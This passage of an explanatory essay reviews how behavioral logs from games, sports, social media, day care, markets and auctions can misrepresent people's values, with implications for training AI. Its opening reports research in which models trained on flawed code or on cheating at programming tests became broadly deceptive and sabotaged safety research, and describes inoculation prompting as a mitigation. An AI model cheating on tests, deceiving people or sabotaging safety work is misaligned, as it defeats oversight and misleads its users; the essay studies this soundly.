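Betley and colleagues, whom El and Zou cite, did find that kind of spread. They trained models to write code with hidden security flaws, and some of the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it to teach a computer security class. Models trained on those examples didn't develop the wider problem.

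People who play the board game Diplomacy agree that players may lie to each other, whereas a colleague hasn't agreed to be lied to. A log of moves and messages usually leaves out that agreement, so a model trained on it could learn that people lie to their allies without learning that all of them had agreed to allow it.

In October 2025, two groups of researchers described a way to supply the missing context, called inoculation prompting. During training, developers instruct the model to produce the unwanted behavior or tell it that the behavior is acceptable. They remove this instruction before anyone uses the model. In one simple experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they instructed the model to answer in Spanish during training, it later wrote in capitals but used Spanish much less often.

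A likely reason is that training changes a model most when the model gave the recorded action a low probability. In the usual set-up, an example pushes up the model's score for the recorded action in proportion to 1 − π(*a* | *s*), where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model already gives it. If a model would tell a certain lie 5% of the time, the push is proportional to 0.95. If the model is told that lying is part of the game, and would then tell the lie 90% of the time, the push is proportional to only 0.1. Because the instruction already makes the lie likely, training puts less pressure on the model to become more dishonest in general.

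Anthropic tried the method on a more serious problem in November 2025. Its researchers had found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tests also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting reduced this wider misconduct by 75 to 90%, even though the model kept cheating on the tests.

A developer could try the same with game logs, by starting each Diplomacy record with a note that the players have agreed to allow lies. They would first have to decide what the note should cover, because players agree to bluffs and broken alliances but not to threats in the chat, and the logs contain both. The method also leaves the model able to lie when it believes it is in a game. Someone might get it to lie in a real negotiation by calling the negotiation a game, which is how Albert Carr defended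 bluffing in business.

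## What have researchers inferred about players' motives from their logs?

Some researchers have tried to work out from logs what players want, which most developers of game-playing AI avoid. Many different rewards are consistent with the same moves, so these researchers have to make assumptions about which motives are possible or how well people play. Their conclusions depend on those assumptions and on what they checked the results against.

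### Five motives in World of Warcraft

In *Beyond Winning and Losing*, Wang, Sun and Zheng (2018) used logs from *World of Warcraft*, an online game in which players explore a shared world, fight monsters and one another, and raise their characters' levels. The logs cover more than 70,000 players on one server over three years. Every ten minutes, they record each character's location, level, guild (a lasting group that players can join) and other details.

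The list of possible motives came from theory and not from these logs. Nick Yee had surveyed 30,000 players of online games and sorted their motives into ten kinds. Wang and colleagues kept five that appeared often in the data and chose a way to measure each one. They then trained a model to estimate *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*), the amount of motive *i*'s reward that a player could collect over time after taking action *a* in situation *s*. An action here means moving to another zone of the map or staying put. The overall attraction of an action is a weighted sum:

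*Q*(*s*, *a*) = φ₁*Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + … + φ₅*Q*₅(*s*, *a*)

The weights φ can't be negative and add up to 1. If players always did what was best by their own weights, no other action would have a higher *Q* than the one they took. Real players don't fit so neatly, so Wang and colleagues looked for the weights that make the total shortfall as small as possible:

minimize over φ: Σ max(0, max *Q*(*s*, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*))

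*a*′ stands for the actions the player could have taken instead. Suppose a dungeon offers 5 units of teamwork and 1 of advancement, while a solo quest offers 4 units of advancement and no teamwork. If teamwork has a weight of 0.16 and advancement 0.40, the dungeon is worth 1.2 and the quest 1.6. A player who picks the dungeon adds the difference, 0.4, to the shortfall, and many such choices would raise the weight on teamwork.

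These are the weights for the players as a whole:

| Motive | How Wang and colleagues measured it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Speed of gaining levels, relative to the average | 0.40 |
| Competition | Visits to places where players fight one another | 0.10 |
| Relationship | Time in the current guild | 0.21 |
| Teamwork | Recent visits to places that involve teamwork | 0.16 |
| Escapism | Length of the recent session and number of days played in a row | 0.12 |

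Wang and colleagues infer from the weights that advancement makes up 40% of players' motivation. But the weights depend on the units used to count each activity. If they had counted battleground visits in pairs, the weight on competition would have had to be about twice as large to explain the same choices.

The measurements also don't support everything the names of the motives imply. Someone who plays for six hours a day may be escaping from something, but may also be a student on vacation or have promised to help their guild. The method can find a weight for long sessions, but it can't show whether they reflect escapism. And because discovery and role-playing aren't among the five motives, the model can only represent a player who wanders around admiring the landscape in terms of those five.

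Wang and colleagues also found that players below level 50 put more weight on advancement than those above it. Warriors, who specialize in fighting, put more weight on advancement, and priests, who heal their teammates, put more on relationships. Guild members valued relationships and teamwork more than players without a guild did.

The last result is partly circular, because time in a guild is the measure of relationship. The difference between priests and warriors is more interesting, but it could arise either because sociable people choose to play priests or because the game gives priests more reason to stay with a group, whoever plays them.

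Changes over time raise the same problem. In November 2008 an expansion raised the maximum level from 70 to 80, and the weight on advancement rose sharply. Wang and colleagues explain that players who had reached the old maximum were rushing through the ten new levels. The game had just given players more progress to make, so the increase probably doesn't mean that thousands of them came to care more about progress that month. The weights can help a game designer see how an update affects play, but they describe players' goals under a particular set of rules.

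Wang and colleagues tested the model by using it to predict which zone players would go to next, out of anywhere from a few to more than a hundred.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Five motives with the fitted weights | 56.5% |
| The same, with small random errors added to the weights | 52.5% |
| A single reward learned directly from the choices | 47.2% |
| Advancement only | 45.9% |
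| A simple imitation model | 31.0% |

The gap of more than ten points between the first method and advancement alone is good evidence that players wanted more than to gain levels. The other comparisons are less informative. The imitation model was a basic classifier, so its low score doesn't show that motives predict better than modern imitation learning would. Wang and colleagues don't compare their results with the guess that a player will stay in the same zone for another ten minutes, which may often be right. They also don't report testing the model on moves left out of the fitting.

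More seriously, Wang and colleagues checked the weights against players' movements but not against players' motives. Yee's survey shows that researchers can ask players why they play, but Wang and colleagues don't report asking any of these players. They do say that their weights agree with earlier studies of the game, which gives some support to the differences between groups.

They also acknowledge that the model has trouble distinguishing unusual aims from poor play. Some players spend hundreds of hours on solo quests and gain levels slowly. They may enjoy the quests, or they may not know a faster way to level. The conference version of *Beyond Winning and Losing* uses a weaker assumption called Pareto optimality, which requires only that players avoid an action if another would serve one motive better without serving any other worse. This allows more kinds of behavior, but a player who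 doesn't know the faster way still breaks the assumption.

### Onions for a stranger

For *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) designed a game around the motive they wanted to measure. They recruited 300 American adults online, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had suggested that Latinos in the United States tend to emphasize group welfare more, so Oliveira and colleagues expected the Latino participants to be more generous.

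The game was a simplified version of *Overcooked*, in which players cook and deliver soup. Each participant controlled a chef on one side of a kitchen and earned 10 points for every soup, which took three onions. The chef on the other side had a separate score and a much longer walk to fetch onions, and called for help when passing a counter between the two sides. The participant could leave an onion on that counter, but this used up time in a 60-second round. The other chef was a computer program, though participants didn't know that.

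In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant and amounted to about 0.4 standard deviations. But group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variation in sharing, so it would be a poor guide to how generous any one player was.

About 48% of the Latino participants were men, compared with 22% of the White participants, and men shared more than women. Oliveira and colleagues found that the difference between the cultural groups remained after they controlled for gender, age and politics. But the AI agents learned from each group's play without these adjustments, so part of the difference between the agents may come from the larger share of men in the Latino group.

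For reward learning, Oliveira and colleagues cut the first round into 2,958 short sequences. Each began when a player picked up an onion and ended when the player put it in their own pot or on the shared counter. Players shared the onion in 476 sequences (16%). If having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 in the reward learned from Latino players and 0.08 in the reward learned from White players. An agent trained on the Latino data tended to share more than one trained on the White data, including in six new kitchen layouts without further training.

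Oliveira and colleagues then tried a very different task, in which an agent with a good income could keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent at each step. They matched the old rewards to the new task by hand, so that "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource". The agent with the Latino reward donated more often.

This shows that a learned reward can be carried over to a task outside the kitchen, which is an advantage over copying moves. No human played the donation game, so whether people's generosity carries over in the same way is untested. Once the researchers had decided that an onion for the other chef corresponds to money for the other agent, an agent that valued the first at 0.27 was always likely to give more than one that valued it at 0.08. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing whether Latino and White participants differ in the donation game.

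### Why the cost of kindness matters

The kitchen game is still more informative than most games, because players lose points by helping. If passing an onion had earned the passer points, both selfish and generous players would have done it. If it had not affected the passer's score, players with only a little goodwill would have helped as readily as very generous ones, and some might have done it out of curiosity. And if the other chef had no use for onions, passing one would not have indicated whether the player cared about that chef.

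When a player loses points by helping, the log can be used to bound how much they value helping. Suppose that sharing an onion loses the player 2 points, and that they value each point at *w*. A player who shares it must value helping at more than 2*w*, while one who refuses must value it at less. A designer could narrow the range further by varying the number of points lost.

But a small *w* makes the limit less informative, and *w* was probably small in this game because participants received $2 whether they delivered ten soups or none. A player who shared many onions may have cared a lot about the other chef or very little about soup. If Latino participants were less interested in the score, they would have shared more without being any kinder. Oliveira and colleagues note that paying participants for each soup might change the difference between the groups.

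Sharing also depended on recent experience. In the second round, participants switched sides, and the program helped a randomly chosen half of them. Those it had helped shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others shared about as much as before. Lasting values don't usually change in a minute, so some of what the game measured was probably gratitude or a sense of what the other player expected.

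### Football coaches who kick too often

Players can also give up points in games that aren't designed to tempt them to. If an analyst knows the best move and the player regularly makes a different one, the player may want something besides the score.

In *Do Firms Maximize?*, Romer (2005) looked for such departures in American football. A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. If it fails, the other team takes over where the ball is. On fourth down, teams usually kick, either punting the ball far down the field to the opponent or trying for a field goal, worth 3 points. They can instead "go for it", using the last attempt to try to gain the remaining yards.

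To compare these options, Romer used play-by-play records of 732 professional games from 1998 to 2000 and estimated what it is worth to have the ball at each point on the field:

*V*(now) = average of [points scored before the next situation ± *V*(next)]

The sign is plus if the same team has the ball next and minus if the opponent does. Romer used only the first quarter, when teams have little reason to worry about the clock or the score. Teams rarely went for it on fourth down, so Romer used 4,733 third-down plays to estimate how well it would work.

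For example, a team two yards from the goal line on fourth down can kick a field goal, which is almost certain to bring 3 points, or try for a touchdown, which has about a three-in-seven chance of bringing 7. The two options average the same number of points, but if the touchdown attempt fails, the opponent starts in a terrible position, right in front of its own goal line. Including the value of that field position, Romer estimated that the attempt is worth about 3.7 points and the kick 2.4, a difference of about 3 percentage points in the chance of winning the game. Teams kicked all nine times they were in this position.

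Across all field positions, Romer found 1,068 fourth downs on which going for it was better on average, and teams kicked on 959 of them. On the 1,604 where kicking was better, they went for it only nine times. If these mistakes were random, we would expect more of them in the other direction. *Revisiting Romer* (Goff and Locke, 2019) found much the same pattern in 12 later seasons.

So coaches seemed to want something other than the best chance of winning, or to be bad at pursuing it. Romer considered both explanations. The first was that coaches, owners or fans might hate to see a team's chances fall because of a failed gamble. In one common position, a punt left a team with about a 51% chance of winning. Going for it worked 64% of the time and led to a 57% chance if it worked and 47% if it didn't, an average of about 53%. To see the two choices as equally good, a coach would have to mind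 a drop in the team's chances about three times as much as they welcomed an equal rise. The second explanation was that coaches might want only to win but rely on intuition that is too cautious.

A third explanation is that coaches were protecting their jobs. People blame the players when a punt leads to defeat, but they blame the coach when a gamble fails. Notre Dame Magazine's *Far Afield* quotes the writer Michael Lewis on going for it: "It may be excellent football strategy, but it's a risky career move." If so, the logged punts were a sensible response to an incentive that isn't in the rulebook.

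In *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023) assumed that coaches' decisions from 2014 to 2022 were the best ones given their attitude to risk, and inferred that attitude from the decisions. A risk-neutral person compares the average result of each option, while a cautious person might compare how each would turn out if things went fairly badly. The researchers found that coaches chose as if they were comparing the bad outcomes, especially in their own half of the field, though they became bolder over the years. This is a useful description of the decisions, but because the method assumes that coaches chose as well as they could, it counts every mistake as a preference.

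Researchers also cite reasons to doubt the standard of best play used to judge coaches. Football records round distances to whole yards, so a team that needs 2 inches and a team that needs 71 inches both appear to need one yard. Coaches are more willing to go for it when they need only inches, and they succeed more often. An analyst who sees only "one yard" will overestimate the chances of the team that needs 71 inches and may call its coach timid for kicking. The studies these researchers review still find coaches too cautious, but less so than they appear in the simplest models.

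### A test that took twenty years

Romer proposed a way to tell the explanations apart. Coaches who kicked because they disliked risk would go on kicking, but if they were making a mistake, better data and analysis would gradually correct it.

Fox Sports counts 456 fourth-down attempts in 2004 and 451 in 2014. The number rose to 766 in 2024, and on December 31, 2025, the Lethbridge Herald reported a record 837, partly crediting the use of statistical analysis. The seasons are slightly longer now, but attempts per game still rose by 60% between 2014 and 2024. Teams also went for it more often in comparable situations. According to ProFootballTalk's *fourth down conversions way up this year* (2020), teams that needed one yard went for it less than half the time in 2017 and 69% of the time early in the 2020 season.

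This counts against the idea that coaches have a fixed dislike of risk, and so against reading a lasting value into the logs of 2000. But it doesn't show that the coaches had been making a mistake. As more teams went for it, and after Philadelphia won a championship with an aggressive style, a failed attempt probably became easier to defend to an owner. Coaches who cared mainly about their jobs would then have changed their behavior too. The slow start fits this explanation quite well, since most coaches knew about Romer's work long before they acted on it, according to Notre Dame Magazine. Teams also succeeded on 57% of attempts in 2024, up from 46% in 2014, so some of the change may be a response to better odds.

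### Golfers who putt better for par

Golf offers a cleaner comparison, because two shots can count equally toward the score but have different names. Each hole has a par, the number of strokes a professional often needs. One stroke under par is a birdie, and one over is a bogey. Only the total over the tournament's 72 holes matters, so a golfer should try equally hard on every putt.

Pope and Schweitzer (2011), in *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?*, analyzed more than 2.5 million putts by 421 professionals, using laser measurements of where each ball lay. Golfers sank birdie putts about 2 to 4 percentage points less often than par putts from the same distance. In 2,828 pairs of putts taken within an inch of each other, on the same hole in the same round, golfers sank 88.0% of the par putts and 83.5% of the birdie putts.

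Researchers have attributed golfers' greater success on par putts than on comparable birdie putts to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. A golfer who misses a par putt finishes the hole over par, which feels like a loss, while one who misses a birdie putt only fails to gain. If a loss feels λ times as large as an equal gain, the golfer has λ times as much reason to concentrate on the par putt. Golfers also tended to hit birdie putts more softly, which is cautious because a missed putt then won't roll far past the hole.

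The gap has other possible explanations. A golfer putting for par has more often putted on that green already and knows how the ball rolls. Matching putts by ball position doesn't remove this advantage. When Pope and Schweitzer accounted for earlier putts, the gap shrank by 20 to 30%, and when they looked only at holes where the previous shot had come from far away, it was under one point but still statistically significant. They also considered nerves, but professionals attempt birdie putts nearly as often as par putts, and the gap was largest in the first round, when pressure should be lowest. It fell from 3.8 points in that round to 2.1 in the last, perhaps because golfers were by then comparing themselves with rivals instead of par.

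Loss aversion seems the best explanation for at least part of the gap between golfers' par and birdie putting, but that doesn't mean avoiding bogeys is one of their values. Pope and Schweitzer estimate that putting as well for birdie as for par would save a golfer more than one stroke per tournament. Saving one stroke per tournament would have been worth an average of about $640,000 to the top 20 players in 2007. They add that concentration may be limited, so golfers might not have been able to improve their birdie putts without harming their par putts. But if they could have, most would surely have preferred the money and the victories.

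Tiger Woods said that big par putts were more important to make than birdie putts, because "you don't ever want to drop a shot". This supports the idea that par matters to golfers while they play. But putting records can't show whether Woods would have defended that attitude after seeing how it hurt his scores.

### Comparing players of the same game

These studies give better evidence of differences between players than of what any group of players values. Many of the errors in the methods affect everyone who plays the same game, so they partly cancel out in a comparison. If rounding to whole yards makes all coaches look too timid, researchers may still be right that one coach is bolder than another. Sandholtz and colleagues cite a model that compares coaches by estimating each one's tendency to go for it, after accounting for the situation and the team's ability. Similarly, the gap between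 par and birdie putts varied among golfers more than chance would explain, although it was not clearly related to their world ranking.

A comparison is fair only if the players face the same options. The chefs in the first round all had the same kitchen and partner, so the difference in sharing came from the participants. Priests and warriors have different abilities, so the difference between them may come from the game.

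Even a fair comparison doesn't show why the players differ, or whether they would differ anywhere else. None of these researchers observed their players outside the game. Oliveira and colleagues could easily have done so by asking participants at the end whether they wanted to give some of their $2 to a stranger.

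## Do records from markets, workplaces and online platforms have the same fault?

People also leave detailed records when they shop, work and scroll through social media. An AI developer who distrusts game logs might turn to these records instead, but that helps only if they lack the features that make game logs hard to interpret.

Behavior logged in competitive games misrepresents what players value mostly because of four features of the games: an imposed score, rivals, limited options, and consent to rules that allow lies and attacks. Markets, workplaces and online platforms share some of these features.

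| Record | Score | Rivals | Options | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive game | Points or rank | Always | Set by the rules | Players join freely and can quit |
| Social media feed | None for someone who only reads | None for someone who only reads | Whatever the platform shows | Users can leave, but may find it hard |
| Market | Money | Often | Goods and prices on offer | Traders agree, but outsiders may not |
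| Job | Pay and targets | Sometimes | Work the employer offers | Workers agree, often out of need |

Someone reading a feed has no score to raise and no opponent to beat. If records of how people use feeds also misrepresent what they value, competition can't be the only cause.

### Potato chips and session lengths

Social media companies mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as whether a user will reply to a post or linger on it. They treat engagement as a sign that the user wants to see the post, which is another use of revealed preference.

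Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform that relies on engagement data to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips or may have hoped the host would take them away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could probably assume the guest wanted more.

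Their model splits a user into an impulsive self and a considered self. After each post, the considered self still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, it gets nothing from further posts. But with probability *p* a post appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one before the considered self can decide to leave. If a post is worth *v* on average while the considered self is interested, and the time would be worth 1 elsewhere, then on average

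session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − 1)/(1 − *q*) − *p*/(1 − *p*)

The term *p*/(1 − *p*) is the number of posts the user reads after having had enough. These posts make the session longer and leave the user worse off.

Suppose *v* is 1.5. One user has no impulsive self and wants 14 posts on average, for a net benefit of 7. Another wants only 10 but has a *p* of 0.8, so impulse adds 4 more. This user also averages 14 posts, but with a net benefit of only 1. If the platform makes its posts more gripping and raises the second user's *p* to 0.9, the average session would grow to 19 posts, for a net loss of 4. The user's considered self can foresee this, so it stops opening the app. The company would see engagement rise for a while, and then one of its most active users would quit.

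Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the platform is trying to make its users happy. It errs because it infers their preferences from their behavior, not because it is greedy.

The model treats the considered self's preferences as the person's real ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say reward learning can't avoid. It is reasonable, but someone who feels guilty about an hour of harmless videos may be too hard on themselves.

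### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how well engagement ranking matches what people say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the site's ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants read the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

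This table shows the difference engagement ranking made compared with showing the newest tweets first. Differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers vary.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed in tweets, all topics | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in tweets, political ones only | +0.75 |
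| Hostility toward political opponents in tweets | +0.24 |
| How readers felt about their political opponents | −0.17 |

Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the site with engagement ranking, which would suggest that they prefer it. When asked, users only slightly preferred the tweets it chose overall, and they disfavored the political tweets it chose, so time spent is a misleading measure of their preferences for political tweets in particular.

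Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the roughly 20 tweets by what each person said they wanted to see. The new selection was less angry and hostile, but largely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. So what people say they want to see may also differ from what they would endorse on reflection, since many would presumably like to understand people they disagree with. The pool was small, though, and about half of it came from engagement ranking, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more often Democrats.

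In one respect, a game log is better evidence of what someone values than a record of scrolling is. A chess player who tries hard to win usually approves of trying to win that evening, even if winning won't matter the next day, whereas a person still scrolling at 2 a.m. may disapprove of scrolling even while doing it.

### Ten shekels for coming late

Even a simple penalty that everyone understands can make records misleading. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay with the children when parents arrived after the 4 p.m. closing time. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers had six centers fine parents 10 shekels (then about $2.70) for being more than ten minutes late. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centers dropped the fine twelve weeks later.

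| Period | Late arrivals per week, centers with the fine | Late arrivals per week, other centers |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Someone who had only the first four weeks of the log might conclude that most parents respect the teachers' time. The same parents' records from the next twelve weeks suggest that many of them will gladly buy that time for 10 shekels, and the records from the last four suggest that they will take even more of it if it's free.

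Correcting for incentives is hardest in the last period. There was no fine in weeks 1–4 or in weeks 17–20, yet lateness was more than twice as high in the later weeks. An analyst who compared only these two periods would see no change in the price of being late, and would probably infer that the parents had become less considerate. To avoid this mistake, the analyst would need to know that a fine had been introduced and removed in between.

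Suppose a parent comes late when the extra time is worth more than *g* + *f*, where *f* is the fine and *g* is the money value of avoiding guilt or worry about what the center might do. A fine of 10 can raise lateness only if it lowers *g* by more than 10. If *g* stays low after the fine ends, lateness should rise a little further, as it did.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations for the drop in *g*. Parents may have feared some unspecified consequence, such as the center expelling their child, until the fine convinced them that nothing worse would happen. Or they may have seen the teacher's patience as a favor that they shouldn't abuse, and then come to see it as a service for sale. The data couldn't show which was right. Either way, parents could have cared about the teachers just as much as before.

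The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data themselves. In a passage quoted in Bet On It's *Revenge of the Game Theorist*, he complains that nobody had checked the research assistants' records for accuracy and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini's *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) reports a repeat of the experiment at ten centers whose managers agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness again rose when the fine was introduced, and this time the further rise after it ended was statistically significant. The new data also identified families, and those most often late before the fine were also most often late during and after it. The log was therefore a better guide to differences between families than to how much any of them respected the teachers.

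The effect may not be general. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (2020), Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues surveyed people about similar situations. In their answers, fines reduced lateness, which returned to its starting level when the fine ended. People may respond differently to real fines than to imaginary ones, but Gneezy and Rustichini also accept that a large enough fine would deter parents. The Haifa results show only that a small penalty can make a record misleading.

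### Ten euros or a mouse

Markets have real rivals and real money, and economists have argued for centuries about whether they make people worse. *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) reports an experiment in which participants could earn money by letting a laboratory mouse die. Laboratories no longer needed these mice and would otherwise have killed them all, according to the University of Bonn's release *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013). The experimenters bought and cared for every mouse that a participant saved.

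In an experiment by Falk and Szech, some participants chose alone between receiving 10 euros and saving a mouse's life. Others bargained in pairs over how to split 20 euros, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. Breyer and Weimann (2014) report in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* that 45.9% of people deciding alone accepted the 10 euros, while 72.2% in the bargaining version were willing to settle for 10 euros or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. They suggested that traders can share the guilt, see others trading and, in larger markets, tell themselves that someone else would make the deal anyway.

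Breyer and Weimann object that the labels are reversed. A shopper deciding whether to pay extra for fair-trade chocolate faces a fixed price and doesn't haggle, just like the participants who decided alone. They also point out that about the same share of mice died in both versions, 45.9% and 47.7%.

Falk and Szech answered the second point by calculating that if 45.9% of people are willing to trade and a deal needs two of them, only about 21% of pairs should have made a deal (0.459 × 0.459). Breyer and Weimann reply that this calculation is wrong, because someone who would accept 5 euros can make a deal with someone who insists on 15. The correct figure depends on how many pairs have minimum prices that add up to 20 or less.

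The more damaging problem is that people deciding alone chose only once, while those bargaining had ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of bargaining from that of repetition. Their participants could take money for themselves or have the experimenters donate 60 Swiss francs, enough for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. The table shows the share of people who were willing, at least once, to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

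| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding without a market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left cell with the bottom right one reproduces Falk and Szech's result. But the large difference came from repetition, since the market had almost no effect in a single round and no statistically significant effect over ten.

Part of that difference arises because the researchers followed Falk and Szech in using each person's lowest price across the ten rounds. When they used the median price instead, the figures for ten rounds fell to about 57% with or without a market. About 60% of people deciding without a market changed their price at least once. Of those, nearly 90% would accept 10 francs or less in their least generous round, but only 42% would in their most generous one.

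If we judge players by the worst thing in their logs, almost everyone who plays often will look bad. A player with a 5% chance of doing something shabby in any one game has a 40% chance of doing it at least once in ten games and a more than 99% chance in a hundred.

Competition in general may still affect conduct a little. In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues had 45 research teams each design an experiment on the question, then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the experiments. On average, competition worsened moral conduct by about 0.09 standard deviations, a small effect. Results varied across the designs by more than chance would explain. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the estimated average and spread, competition would improve moral conduct in about three designs out of ten. So we can't tell how far, or even in which direction, a record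 misrepresents people's morals just from knowing that it comes from a competition.

### People who don't trade

Some participants refused to trade a mouse's life for money under any conditions. *Markets Tempt*, a personal web page, quotes Falk and Szech as reporting that 22.2% of traders in the bargaining version never made a deal. In a version where people decided alone at a range of prices, 27.1% refused even 50 euros.

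Such refusals are visible only in some kinds of record. In *Where to look for the morals in markets?*, Sutter, Huber and colleagues (2019) ran markets in which some trades harmed third parties. People's moral concerns reduced the number of trades but had little effect on prices. Someone who studied only the prices would miss these concerns, because a person who won't trade never agrees to a price. Game logs have a similar gap, since a person who finds Diplomacy too treacherous to play leaves no log of it.

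Harming an outsider is also better evidence about a person's morals than bluffing at poker, because the mouse and the leprosy patient, unlike a poker opponent, never agreed to take part.

### Work is not play

Most people look for a job because they need the money, and they can't drop the goal of earning it at the end of the day the way players stop caring about green tokens when a game ends. Their behavior at work therefore reflects lasting concerns more than most moves in a game do. But pay and targets still work like a score. A warehouse log that shows someone packing 200 boxes an hour may reflect a quota, a fear of dismissal or pride in the work. Some workers also come to care about the target itself, which Nguyen calls value capture.

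Pay schemes may change people's moral views. In *Markets and morality*, Chen and Reinhart (2025) randomly assigned workers in several countries to different market conditions. In low-income countries, paying people according to how they ranked against one another strengthened their commitment to moral rules that hold whatever the consequences, especially toward people outside their own group. A record from such a workplace may therefore partly reflect values that the pay scheme helped to produce.

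Financial need makes work records hard to compare. Suppose two warehouse workers care equally about spending Sundays with their children, and a free Sunday is worth 200 to each of them on a common scale. On that scale, a dollar is worth 1 to the first worker and 2 to the second, whose rent is overdue. The first will work a Sunday for anything over $200, and the second for anything over $100. An analyst who ignored the rent would conclude that the second worker cares half as much about Sundays. The analyst doesn't know what a dollar is worth to each worker, just as someone studying Diplomacy records doesn't know what a point is worth to each player.

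Still, a choice under pressure shows what someone will give up, and for what. The second worker puts paying the rent ahead of a Sunday at home, and might defend that choice on reflection. Refusals under pressure are even more informative. A worker who turns down $150 when a dollar is worth 1 to them must value a free Sunday at 150 or more, but if they turn it down when the rent is overdue and a dollar is worth 2, they must value it at 300 or more.

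## When can the game's incentives be separated from the player's values?

The two warehouse workers were hard to compare because nobody had recorded what a dollar was worth to each of them. Auctions partly avoid this problem because economists measure an item's value to a bidder in the same money the bidder pays. They have also worked out how to correct bids for the incentives an auction's rules create.

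### From bids to values

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder gets the item and pays that bid. A bidder who offers what the item is worth to them gains nothing by winning, so people bid less than that, by an amount that depends on the competition.

Suppose *n* bidders care only about their average profit, and each one's value for the item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, each bids (*n* − 1)/*n* of their value, or half with two bidders and four-fifths with five. A logged bid of 0.40 therefore means a value of 0.80 if there were two bidders and 0.50 if there were five. Someone who treated bids as values would think the people who bid 0.40 in these two auctions wanted the item equally.

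Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions*, showed that an analyst can recover the spread of values without assuming that it has any particular shape. Let *G*(*b*) be the share of bids at or below *b*, and *g*(*b*) the density of bids around *b*. Someone with value *v* who bids *b* wins only if all *n* − 1 rivals bid less, so their expected profit is

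(*v* − *b*) × *G*(*b*)^(*n* − 1)

A slightly higher bid wins more often but leaves less profit. At the best bid these two effects balance, which gives

*v* = *b* + *G*(*b*) / [(*n* − 1) × *g*(*b*)]

The second term is how much the bidder held back, and the analyst can calculate it from the log. When values are evenly spread, *G*(*b*)/*g*(*b*) equals *b*, so a bid of 0.40 implies a value of 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 with two bidders and 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 with five.

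The method is practical because the analyst doesn't have to solve for the equilibrium. Athey and Haile (2006) explain in *Empirical Models of Auctions* that each bidder in equilibrium responds optimally to how the others bid, which the analyst can often learn from the log.

Nobody can check value estimates from a real auction, because nobody knows the true values. Bajari and Hortacsu (2003), in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, therefore used bids from laboratory auctions in which the experimenters had assigned each bidder a value. They estimated the values with four methods, two of which allowed for bidders who were less than fully rational. A slightly modified version of the method above, which let bidders differ from one another, produced a spread of values quite close to the true one. They found the modification by accident and weren't sure why it helped, but they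 mention the possibility that some participants got a small thrill from winning.

So an analyst can sometimes infer players' private numbers from how they compete. But the experimenters had made up those numbers, and bidders had no more reason to care about them after the session than Nguyen's friends had to care about green tokens. The method recovered people's goals during play, so it doesn't refute the strong thesis, which is about players' lasting values.

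### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that the analyst knows the rules and that the bidders compete. Athey and Haile describe a study of timber auctions in which bidding at open auctions in several national forests was less aggressive than competition would predict. Collusion may be the reason, but an analyst who assumed competition would conclude that the bidders valued the timber less.

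"Value" here also means only what a bidder would gain by getting the item, whatever the reason, so a dealer and a collector who would each pay up to $500 for a painting count as having the same value. Even this can be hard to isolate. An oil field may be worth the same to every company, but none of them knows how much, and the winner is often the company that overestimated it most. Sensible bidders lower their bids further to allow for this, so the formula above would give too low a value.

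A road builder's bid can also depend on later auctions, because winning a contract today leaves fewer crews for tomorrow's. In one study that Athey and Haile review, this effect accounted for about half of the gap between builders' bids and their values. Diplomacy players similarly have reason to spare an ally they will need next season, which could look like loyalty.

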